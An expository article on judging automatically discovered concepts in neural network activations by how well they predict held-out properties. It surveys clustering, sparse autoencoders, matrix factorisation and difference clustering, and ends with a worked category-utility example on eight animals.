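# Scoring automatically discovered concepts in neural networks by the properties they predict

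## Concepts, activations and the idea that a good category predicts

Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, work in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers. To find out what a network has learnt, researchers search these lists for recurring patterns, which they call concepts, such as a pattern common to photographs of dogs or to verbs in the past tense. Much of this search is now automated, using clustering or sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn to rebuild the numbers from a few active units), and it produces thousands of candidate concepts. One way to decide which of them are good comes from the philosophy and psychology of categories, where several writers have held that a good category lets people predict things about its members.

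### Activations and the forms a concept can take

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own activation at each layer. GPT-2 small, an early language model, computes 768 numbers per token at each layer. These numbers can be used as coordinates, so that each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space and a million tokens form a cloud of a million points.

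The shape of the cloud carries information, but a single axis of the space is usually hard to interpret. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes individual coordinates as typically "polysemantic", meaning that each one mixes several features that a person would keep apart. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The methods therefore look for structure across many axes at once.

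Concept discovery methods can return a cluster, a direction or a sparse latent. A cluster is a region of activation space, and an input is either in it or out of it. A direction is a line through the space, and every input has a score for how far along the line its point lies, so membership comes in degrees. A sparse latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder's code. It also has a direction, but its value is zero on most inputs and positive on a few, so it has a boundary as well as a scale. Any later test needs to know which inputs fall under the concept. This is clear for a cluster and nearly clear for a latent, which covers the inputs where its value is above zero. For a direction, someone has to choose a cut-off.

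In *The Structure and Formation of Natural Categories*, Fisher and Langley (1990) call learning "unsupervised" when no external tutor supplies the classes. In the supervised case, a researcher chooses a property such as stripes, collects pictures with and without it, and computes the direction that best separates their activations. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), supervised directions have a specified meaning but cover only the properties that someone thought to supply, whereas unsupervised dictionaries cover more of the activation but leave the meaning of each latent open. If an unsupervised method finds a latent for dogs, the researcher still has to work out that it represents dogs.

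People usually name the concepts afterwards. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes how this is done for image models: people look at the images that best represent a concept, or at maps of the image regions that drive it, and decide what it is. Räz worries, on philosophical grounds, that example images leave a concept's meaning underdetermined. They show only part of its extension, the collection of things that fall under it. Its meaning includes what follows from falling under it, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. A person may therefore see aeroplanes in the images when the network is picking out shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

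### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Many discovery methods already come with a score, since they work by minimising the error with which the concepts rebuild the original activations. A common form, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports for sparse autoencoders, is

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ its rebuilt version and x̄ the mean activation in the evaluation data. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and a method that returned the mean every time would score 0.

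This formula doesn't depend on what any concept means. If each of the network's own neurons is treated as a "concept", the reconstruction is perfect, with an R² of exactly 1, even though neurons are the mixed coordinates that these methods are meant to untangle. A sparse autoencoder is more constrained because only a few of its latents can be active at a time. This rules out many useless solutions, but it doesn't give the remaining ones a meaning.

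Reconstruction error can be misleading even as a measure of how faithfully the concepts represent the network. *FACE* (2025) took concepts that two earlier methods had extracted from an image classifier, rebuilt the activations from them, and fed the rebuilt activations back into the classifier. In one case, with pictures of English springer spaniels, the classifier still gave the right label, but its probabilities across all the labels were far from the original ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in some models one component dominates the activations, so an autoencoder that rebuilds this component accurately can score well while making substantial errors in everything else. Both results concern fidelity to the network rather than the meaning of the concepts, but they leave little reason to treat a low reconstruction error as a general sign of quality.

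To measure meaning, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports, alongside R², the probability that the latent is more active on an example that contains a concept than on one that doesn't. Computing this requires knowing which examples contain the concept, and that knowledge has to come from outside the activations. From here on, "property" means a fact about an input that people can check without looking at the activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether an animal can swim. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) relies on properties in this way, matching the concepts its method learnt to human annotations wherever a dataset had them.

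### Prediction as the test of a category

Matching a concept to one property gives it a name but doesn't show that it is a good concept. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a scientific classification forms groups about which people can assert a greater number of general propositions, and more important ones, than about any other groups made from the same things. He contrasted this with the Linnaean arrangement of plants, which sorted them chiefly by the number of their stamens and pistils. Botanists could apply it easily, but Mill thought it was of little use beyond helping them remember those numbers, because they could seldom say anything else that was true of all the plants with, for example, five stamens and one pistil.

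Mill used the word "Kind" only for groups whose members share an inexhaustible number of properties, so that people keep discovering new ones and expect to find more. White horses are not a Kind, because beyond what all horses share, they have in common only their whiteness and whatever causes it or follows from it. Someone classifying a Kind has to find a few definite properties that indicate the rest.

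Two of Mill's qualifications apply to concepts found in neural networks. The first is that a visually obvious division can be uninformative. Mill considered dividing plants into trees, shrubs and herbs as artificial as classifying them by their number of stamens, because so few other differences go with the division. By the same reasoning, similarity among the images that most activate a latent is not enough to show that the latent is informative. The second is that the importance of a property depends on the purpose of the classification. Mill accepted that whales are fish for someone regulating the whale fishery but not for an anatomist. Any score based on properties therefore depends on whose list of properties it uses.

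Psychologists later gave the idea a quantitative form. In John Anderson's 1991 account, categories exist to help people predict an object's unobserved features. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) restate Anderson's assumptions that people learn the categories that minimise their squared error in predicting features, and that the world consists of separate categories within which features vary independently. Independence means that once someone knows an animal is a bird, learning that it has wings doesn't help them guess whether it sings. MacLellan and colleagues replace squared error with an information measure and arrange the categories in a hierarchy. They report that the resulting model fits three classic sets of human data at least as well as older models do. For one of those sets, they chose a smoothing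 parameter by its fit to the data, so that result is somewhat weaker evidence than a prediction made without such tuning.

Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure of how good a single category is. It is based on the category utility hypothesis, that a category is useful to the extent that it improves a person's ability to predict the features of its members. Corter and Gluck (1992) state the hypothesis in full in *Explaining Basic Categories*. They argue that an animal looking for food has to know whether a plant is poisonous, nutritious or tough, and because the animal's needs change over time, accurate information about nearly any feature will be useful at some point.

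Whether a category improves prediction depends on the base rate, which is how often a property occurs regardless of category. In Corter and Gluck's example, all tabloid newspapers use black ink and 90 per cent have pictures on the cover. Black ink is more certain, but knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid doesn't help predict it, because all other newspapers use black ink too. Knowing this does help predict pictures, since only 60 per cent of newspapers overall have them on the cover.

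Accuracy alone would favour very narrow categories. A robin is more likely to fly than a bird is, but "robin" applies to far fewer of the things people meet, so the formula for category utility also weights a category by how common it is. This trade-off might explain why most people shown a picture say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair", and why they recognise objects fastest at that middle level. Short, familiar words could also be the cause, so experimenters have built artificial categories at three levels of generality, with features arranged so that the formula should favour the middle level. Typically, people learnt or named the middle level fastest.

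These experiments are evidence about people, so they don't show that a network's concepts should be at the level people prefer. The argument from usefulness applies more readily to networks, because a concept that improves predictions about inputs does so for whoever uses it, wherever the concept came from.

The hypothesis still has a gap, at least for this use, because it does not restrict which features count. Linnaeus's class of plants with five stamens predicts the number of stamens perfectly, and a score that includes stamen counts will reward it for that. To find out whether a group has Mill's richness, a tester has to score it on features that were not used to define it.

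### Three meanings of "held out"

Kemp and Jern (2013), in *A taxonomy of inductive problems*, describe human inductive inference in terms of objects, features, categories and relations. For testing concepts, it helps to picture the objects and features as a table with a row for each input and a column for each property. A tester can withhold rows, columns, or the cells where a new row meets a new column. All three are called "held out", but they support different claims.

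Suppose a method clusters a network's activations for 300 animal names, and a researcher keeps one cluster because most of the animals in it can fly.

**New instances, known properties.** The researcher runs 100 more names through the network, sees which land in the cluster, and counts how many of those can fly. A good result is evidence that the link between the cluster and flying wasn't a coincidence in the first 300 names, but it can't show that the cluster carries any information beyond flying. Much of the psychological evidence comes from tests like this. In one test by MacLellan and colleagues, a program studied 132 cards describing fictional people and the clubs they belonged to, then guessed the clubs for a test set. It did best on the most typical members, who hadn't appeared in training, although their clubs had. Scores that pair each concept with its best-matching annotation need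 new instances for the same reason, because the annotation was already used to help pick the concept.

A cluster can also be tested on new properties of known instances. The researcher goes back to the original 300 animals and looks up which of them lay eggs, a fact nobody used to find or choose the cluster. If egg-laying is more common inside the cluster than among all 300, then the cluster, unlike Linnaeus's class for the most part, is informative about something other than the reason for keeping it. But the result covers only these 300 animals, and small clusters pass the test too easily. Fisher and Langley repeat the psychologist Douglas Medin's point that categories with a single member have the greatest possible internal similarity. For the same reason, a cluster of one trivially predicts every property of its member. With four or five members and a long list of properties, some impressive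 agreements will turn up by chance.

A test can also use both new instances and new properties. The researcher calculates the rate of egg-laying among the cluster's members in the 300, uses it to predict egg-laying for those of the 100 new names that fall in the cluster, and then looks up the answers. Success supports the stronger claim that someone who knows only that a new input falls under the concept can predict a fact about it that was not used to find or choose the concept. This comes closest to what Mill expected of a Kind.

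A held-out property is withheld from the discovery method and the researcher. The language model was probably trained on text saying that sparrows lay eggs, and the test allows this. A new property may also be correlated with a known one. Most animals that fly also lay eggs, so the cluster might predict egg-laying only because it tracks flight. To rule that out, the researcher has to check whether cluster membership predicts egg-laying better than "can fly" does alone.

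## How unsupervised methods find concepts in activations

To test a concept on held-out inputs or properties, the tester has to know what was used to find it. Both this and which inputs fall under the concept depend on the discovery method. The main methods are clustering, sparse autoencoders, matrix factorisation and, since late 2025, clustering the differences between activations. For each, the user supplies a large table of activations and chooses how many concepts to look for.

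### Clustering

Clustering puts activations that lie close together into the same group. The agglomerative version starts with every activation in a group of its own and merges two groups at a time until only one is left. Under Ward's rule, the next merger is always the one that adds least to the total squared distance between activations and the means of their groups. Merging groups A and B adds

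|A|·|B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where |A| is the number of activations in A and μ_A is their mean. Groups with nearby means therefore merge early, and at a given distance a small group merges more cheaply than a large one. The order of the mergers forms a tree, and the user gets K clusters by stopping when K groups remain.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied this method to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They took 250,000 sentences from a news collection, about 5 million tokens, and cut the tokens to about 210,000 by dropping words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They needed a small sample because Ward clustering's memory use grows with the square of the number of activations, and 200,000 activations already require about 400 gigabytes. They then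 clustered each layer separately into 1,000 groups. Two standard statistics for choosing K had given unreliable results, so they picked a number that avoided both very large clusters and clusters with fewer than five distinct words.

The levels of the tree above the 1,000 clusters also contain information. For example, two sibling clusters both held decimal numbers, with percentages in one and sums of money in the other. Annotators looked at 187 clusters alongside their siblings and judged that 142 would still form a meaningful group if merged.

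K-means scales to far more data. It picks k starting centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Neither step increases the total squared distance from activations to their centres, but the result can depend on the starting centres.

A 2026 experiment applied k-means recursively to activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. It collected activations for nearly 25 million tokens of text and used a random 1 million of them for training. Before clustering, it subtracted the mean activation and scaled every activation to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the clustering depended only on direction. K-means first produced 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two,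 five times in succession, which gave 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters at the bottom of the tree. The experiment then assigned each of the nearly 25 million activations to its nearest bottom-level cluster.

Some of the splits look sensible. One cluster of nouns split into physical and abstract things, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs split badly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. A method that always splits clusters in two will do so even where the data have no natural division.

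About 24 million of the Qwen tokens were not used in training, so they could serve as held-out instances. But they come from the same documents as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, so holding out whole documents would be a stricter test.

Besides the number of clusters, the user chooses the layer, the scaling and the tokens to include. The choice of tokens limits what clustering can find. Dalvi and colleagues dropped prepositions, so their BERT clusters could not include one for them. The Qwen tree, by contrast, has several clusters for "in" alone, including one for "in" after a verb and another for "in" at the start of a sentence.

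### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each token in a single group, even though a token can be a verb, in the past tense and part of a medical text at the same time. Sparse autoencoders instead treat an activation as a sum of several features. The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect such sums, and to expect that they are hard to separate into features.

A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent many more features than that by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which causes some interference. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to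 zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time. It would also explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features.

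A sparse autoencoder looks for a large dictionary of directions such that every activation is close to a sum of a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and the decoder as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The input x is an activation of n numbers, and the code f(x) has m numbers, one for each latent. W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, all of which the autoencoder learns. In the simplest design, σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus a constant. Training minimises

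L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)) + α L_aux

where S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, λ sets how much reconstruction error the user will accept in return for sparsity, and L_aux is an extra term that only some designs use.

The original design takes S to be the sum of the latent values. Halving every value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would then halve the penalty without changing x̂, so the usual recipe fixes the decoder directions at length 1. Even with this fix, the penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active.

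The **TopK** autoencoder drops the penalty. For each input, it keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so the user directly chooses how many latents are active. This number is the same for every input, however simple or complicated. A variant called BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the largest b × k values across a batch of b inputs. During training, whether a latent is active on one input then depends on the other inputs in the batch, so after training the autoencoder uses a fixed threshold instead. TopK designs use L_aux to revive "dead" latents, which are no longer active on any input, by training them on the error left by the other latents.

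**Matryoshka** autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and rebuild the activation several times, using longer and longer stretches of the list. The loss is the sum of all the errors,

L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖² + α L_aux

where x̂ⱼ uses only the first mⱼ latents. In one configuration, from Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary has 16,384 latents and the nested stretches contain the first 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and finally all of them. The first 512 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours broad patterns there and leaves the detail to later latents. The aim is to keep general concepts intact alongside specific ones, which ordinary sparse autoencoders often fail to do because of feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's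 inputs.

### Factorising the activations of an MLP

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can point anywhere in activation space. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation builds each concept out of a small group of the network's own neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, apply it to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each layer in which a large set of neurons responds to the current token and the layer adds up their contributions. They record the neurons' values for n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and look for two smaller matrices such that

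A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z gives the weight of every neuron in one concept. Y has one row per concept and one column per token, and each entry is the amount of that concept in that token. Only Y must be nonnegative, which is why the factorization is called "semi-nonnegative". Concepts can therefore be added but not subtracted to build a token's activation, which tends to produce concepts that people can interpret.

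The algorithm fills Y with random numbers between 0 and 1 and Z with draws from a normal distribution, and then improves the two in turn. With Y fixed, the best Z has a direct solution,

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

which is ordinary least squares with a small constant λ for numerical stability. With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a correction factor:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

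Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The factor is never negative, so Y stays non-negative. During training, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each column of Z and sets the others to zero, so each concept involves only a small fraction of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many concepts are active for each input.

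The user chooses the number of concepts and the percentage of weights to keep. Shafran and colleagues used between 100 and 400 concepts, far fewer than a typical sparse autoencoder has, and they leave open whether the method scales to thousands. They also used little training text. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and had a language model write ten sentences for each. The factorisation used no labels, but the choice of sentences determined much of what it could find, so those 20 topics could not count as held-out properties in a later test.

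Applying the method again to Z, with fewer concepts, gives a hierarchy. In GPT-2 small, concepts for single days merged into parts of the week and then into a general concept of a day. Shafran and colleagues checked the grouping by intervening on a larger version of the model. Amplifying the neurons common to all the weekday concepts raised the model's scores for all seven day names, while amplifying the neurons belonging to only one day raised that day's score and lowered nearly all the others. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for days of the week, but the test covered only one family of concepts, which is unusually tidy.

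### Clustering differences between activations

Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation are fitted to reconstruct the activations. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) instead look for differences that recur between inputs. The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who held that concepts arise from difference and repetition. For example, when two paintings both show a wheat field but only one is by Van Gogh, subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the paintings have in common and leaves something closer to a difference in style. If similar differences appear between many other pairs, that is some reason to treat them as a concept.

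The method draws N random pairs from N activations, using each activation once on each side of the subtraction, because computing the difference between every two would take about N² subtractions. It then applies k-means to the N differences. Each cluster centre is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, and an input's score on the concept is the projection of its activation onto that direction.

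Cornet and colleagues justify the use of differences through discriminant analysis, a classical technique for separating two labelled groups. The direction that best separates groups A and B is

c ∝ (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)

where μ_A and μ_B are the group means and Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices, which describe the shapes of the two clouds of points. If both clouds are perfectly round, the matrices drop out and c points along the difference between the means. The method treats each activation in a pair as the centre of such a round cloud. Real clouds need not be round, and Cornet and colleagues also tried a version that estimated their shapes from neighbouring points, but it did no better. That may only mean that the shapes are hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

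Plain k-means on the differences has a weakness. Some differences give projections that are near zero for most inputs and very large for a few. Such differences dominate the distances and produce many nearly identical clusters. The method therefore measures the skewness of the projections,

skewness = Σᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄)³ / (Nσ³)

where Xᵢ is the projection of input i, X̄ is the mean of the projections and σ is their standard deviation. If the skewness is negative, the method reverses the direction, so that the long tail always lies on the positive side. It then gives each difference a weight of 1 divided by its skewness.

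For example, suppose a difference has a projection of 10 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its skewness is about 9.8, so its weight is about 0.1. If the projection is 10 for one input in five, the skewness is 1.5 and the weight about 0.67. A difference with a larger weight counts for more when k-means recomputes the average that defines its centre. The weight doesn't change which centre is nearest, because it multiplies the difference's distance to every centre equally. Oddly, the formula gives an enormous weight to a direction with almost symmetrical projections.

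The weighting made the concepts much more diverse. Cornet and colleagues measured diversity by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. For 6,144 concepts from CLIP, an image model, the weights raised it from 17.9 to 124.4, and for DeBERTa, a text model, from 5.65 to 182.0. A TopK autoencoder scored 96.1 and 183.9 on the same activations. The weighted concepts also predicted labelled properties better than the unweighted ones. The user chooses only the layer, the data and the number of concepts.

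### How concepts change with the random seed and the dictionary size

K-means, sparse autoencoders and semi-nonnegative factorisation all start from random numbers, so running the same method again can give different concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the concepts differ in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

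Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximize the total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of latents were shared. For one with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

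Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the older penalty on latent values were more stable than TopK ones. Some latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted quite well where it would be active. Any single run therefore probably misses several interpretable concepts.

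Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for part of this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The unstable latents lie in low-dimensional regions of activation space that reappear across runs, even though the individual latents do not. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and two runs may recover the same plane with different axes. If this is right, runs with different seeds have more in common than the counts of shared latents indicate. That overlap is little help to someone scoring latents one at a time, because a property may line up with an axis in one run and fall between two axes in the next.

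The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference versions, but only 2 per cent of the latents in a BatchTopK autoencoder matched the reference by the same strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, that share rose to 29 per cent. For an autoencoder of the original design, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. This is another reason not to rely on reconstruction error when judging single concepts.

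Cornet and colleagues also tested consistency across seeds, but by a looser standard. They matched each concept from one run to the concept in another run whose scores correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations. For CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, clustering differences gave 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.23 for a Matryoshka one. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, clustering did better than TopK in seven and slightly worse in two. Several concepts can share the same best match under this measure, so a set full of near-duplicates would score well. The figures are not comparable with the percentages from Paulo and Belrose. The Qwen experiment did not test its clusters with different seeds.

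Changing the size of the dictionary changes the concepts more systematically. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. As the dictionary grew, the number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell by more than half. To see what the extra latents did, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had no similar latent. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, so the autoencoder added it twice.

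Many latents of this redundant type are narrower versions of an earlier one. In an often-cited case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. Others combine earlier latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A large dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active per input. The training objective favours this because it is sparser.

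Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of concepts by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The components accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it supports the claim. They conclude that no single dictionary size suits every purpose and advise trying several. For property scores, it also makes sense to repeat the discovery with several seeds and report how much the scores vary.

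### Partitions, overlapping latents and thresholds

Clustering assigns each input to exactly one cluster at each level of the tree, while the other methods give each input a value for every concept.

| Method | What one input receives | How to decide membership |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | One cluster, plus the larger clusters above it in the tree | Already decided |
| Sparse autoencoder | A value for every latent, nearly all of them zero | Any value above zero, or a higher cut-off |
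| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | A non-negative amount of every concept | A cut-off |
| Clustering of differences | A positive or negative projection for every concept | A cut-off |

When clusters partition the inputs, their shares of the inputs add up to 1, and the sum of their rates of a property, weighted by those shares, equals the base rate. This doesn't hold for latents that overlap. With the six latents for colours and shapes, every input falls under two concepts, so the shares add up to 2, and a score that sums over concepts will count each input twice.

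A partition can divide the inputs in only one way at a time. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, three clusters formed by colour predict colour perfectly, but guesses about shape are still right only one time in three. The six overlapping latents, one for each colour and each shape, predict both. With nine latents for the combinations, "blue square" predicts blueness perfectly when it is active, but it is active for only a third of the blue inputs. A test based on the single best latent for "blue" will therefore score the dictionary of six higher, even if the dictionary of nine is sparser and reconstructs the activations just as well.

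The share of a latent's tokens that have a property depends on the activation cut-off. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, 400 of which are verbs, and 180 of its 200 strongest activations are on verbs. With a cut-off at zero, 40 per cent of the tokens are verbs. A cut-off that keeps only the strongest 200 raises this to 90 per cent but leaves out more than half of the verbs. A tester who tries several cut-offs and reports the best has used the property to define the concept, so the property is no longer held out. The cut-off has to be set without using the property, for example by a fixed rule applied to every latent.

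Y covers only the tokens used in the factorisation. For new text, Shafran and colleagues used the cosine similarity between a concept and each token's activation, so membership for held-out instances depends on a different kind of number from those in Y.

A graded score avoids the cut-off by predicting the property from the value itself. The usual tool is logistic regression on a single number,

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

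where s is the input's value on the concept. Cornet and colleagues score concepts in this way. The tester still has to fit the constants a and b to inputs whose property is known, and then check the prediction on new instances.

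## Category utility: the formula and a worked example

After deciding which inputs fall under each concept, a tester measures how much membership helps with prediction. Gluck and Corter's category utility does this by comparing how well someone can guess an item's attributes with and without knowing its category. The following example uses eight animals.

| Animal | Feathers | Flies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
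| Robin | yes | yes | small |
| Sparrow | yes | yes | small |
| Eagle | yes | yes | large |
| Penguin | yes | no | large |
| Trout | no | no | small |
| Salmon | no | no | small |
| Shark | no | no | large |
| Eel | no | no | large |

The attributes to guess are "feathers" and "flies". Size is only an alternative way to divide the animals.

### Why cue validity fails

Cue validity, an older measure, is the probability that something with a given feature belongs to a category, P(category | feature). Everything in the table that flies is a bird, so flying has a cue validity of 1 for "bird". In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people prefer the categories with the highest cue validity, such as "chair".

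Cue validity never falls when a category gets wider, a problem that Corter and Gluck credit the psychologist Gregory Murphy with pointing out. Everything in the example that flies is a bird, but it is also an animal, so the category containing all eight animals has a cue validity of 1 for flying, as it does for every other feature. Yet knowing that something belongs to that category doesn't help anyone guess whether it flies. A latent that was active on every token of a text would get the same perfect score. Cue validity measures how well a feature predicts the category, whereas predicting a member's features requires the reverse probability, P(feature | category). That probability has the opposite fault of favouring very narrow categories, as the comparison of robins with birds showed.

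One compromise is to multiply the two probabilities, which the psychologist Gregory Jones proposed in 1983 under the name "collocation". Corter and Gluck tried it on an earlier experiment with 16 drawings of made-up tools, grouped at three levels of generality. People took 678 milliseconds on average to confirm that a tool belonged to a middle-level category, 723 for the narrowest level and 879 for the broadest. But collocation gave the broadest level the top score, 3.50 against 3.25 for the middle, because it doesn't penalise variety within a category. If a category contains tools with three different handles, and no tool outside it has any of them, collocation scores the handles as highly as if every member had the same one.

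### From guesses to a formula

Corter and Gluck derive category utility from a guessing game. A person has to guess each attribute of an item and knows how common each value is. They assume that the person matches probabilities, which means guessing each value as often as it occurs. Three of the four birds fly, so someone who knows only that an animal is a bird guesses "flies" three times in four and is right on three-quarters of those occasions. The expected score for this attribute is

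(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625

In general, the expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities of the values. It is highest, at 1, when one value is certain, and lowest when all values are equally likely.

Always guessing the most common value would do better, since it would be right for 75 per cent of birds. Corter and Gluck chose matching because experiments suggest that people do it. That reason doesn't apply to neural networks, but Fisher (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, gives one that does: always guessing the most common value ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens are numbers, and a method divides the tokens into two equal groups, in which 1 per cent and 19 per cent are numbers. Someone who always guesses the most common value will say "not a number" for both groups and be right 90 per cent of the time, the same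 as without the division. The division is informative, but only the matching score rises. This matters because many of the properties that researchers look for in networks are rare.

Fisher used the measure in Cobweb, a program that builds a tree of categories. For a division of the items into K categories, his formula is

CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [ Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)² ]

where P(Cₖ) is the share of items in category k, and Vᵢⱼ is the jth possible value of attribute Aᵢ. The first double sum is the expected number of attributes guessed correctly for a member of the category, and the second is the expected number for an item of unknown category. The difference is the gain from knowing the category. The formula weights each category's gain by its size, adds the results and divides by K.

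By Bayes' rule, P(Cₖ) P(V | Cₖ)² equals P(V) P(Cₖ | V) P(V | Cₖ), so the formula still includes cue validity, P(Cₖ | V), and its first part is collocation weighted by how common each value is. But because the sum squares the probabilities, variety within a category now lowers the score. On the made-up tools, category utility is 0.47 for the middle level, which is also the best level by reaction time, and about 0.3 for the other two.

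### Scoring the eight animals

When the category is unknown, the expected score for feathers is (4/8)² + (4/8)² = 0.5, and for flight it is (3/8)² + (5/8)² = 0.531. The total is 1.031 expected correct guesses out of two.

Now divide the animals into birds and fish.

- Birds: all have feathers, which gives 1, and three in four fly, which gives 0.625. The total is 1.625.
- Fish: none have feathers and none fly, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.
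- Each group contains half the animals, so the average is 0.5 × 1.625 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.813.
- The gain is 1.813 − 1.031 = 0.781, and dividing by two categories gives 0.391.

The division by size scores much lower. Of the four small animals, two have feathers and two fly, which gives a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Of the four large ones, two have feathers and one flies, which gives 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125. The average is 1.063, the gain is 0.031, and the score is 0.016. The small group alone has a negative gain because its members' properties are slightly harder to guess than those of the eight animals as a whole.

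With each animal in a category of its own, every guess is right.

| Division | Correct guesses, category known | Gain over 1.031 | K | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds / fish | 1.813 | 0.781 | 2 | 0.391 |
| Flying / not flying | 1.800 | 0.769 | 2 | 0.384 |
| Flying birds / penguin / fish | 2.000 | 0.969 | 3 | 0.323 |
| Eight single animals | 2.000 | 0.969 | 8 | 0.121 |
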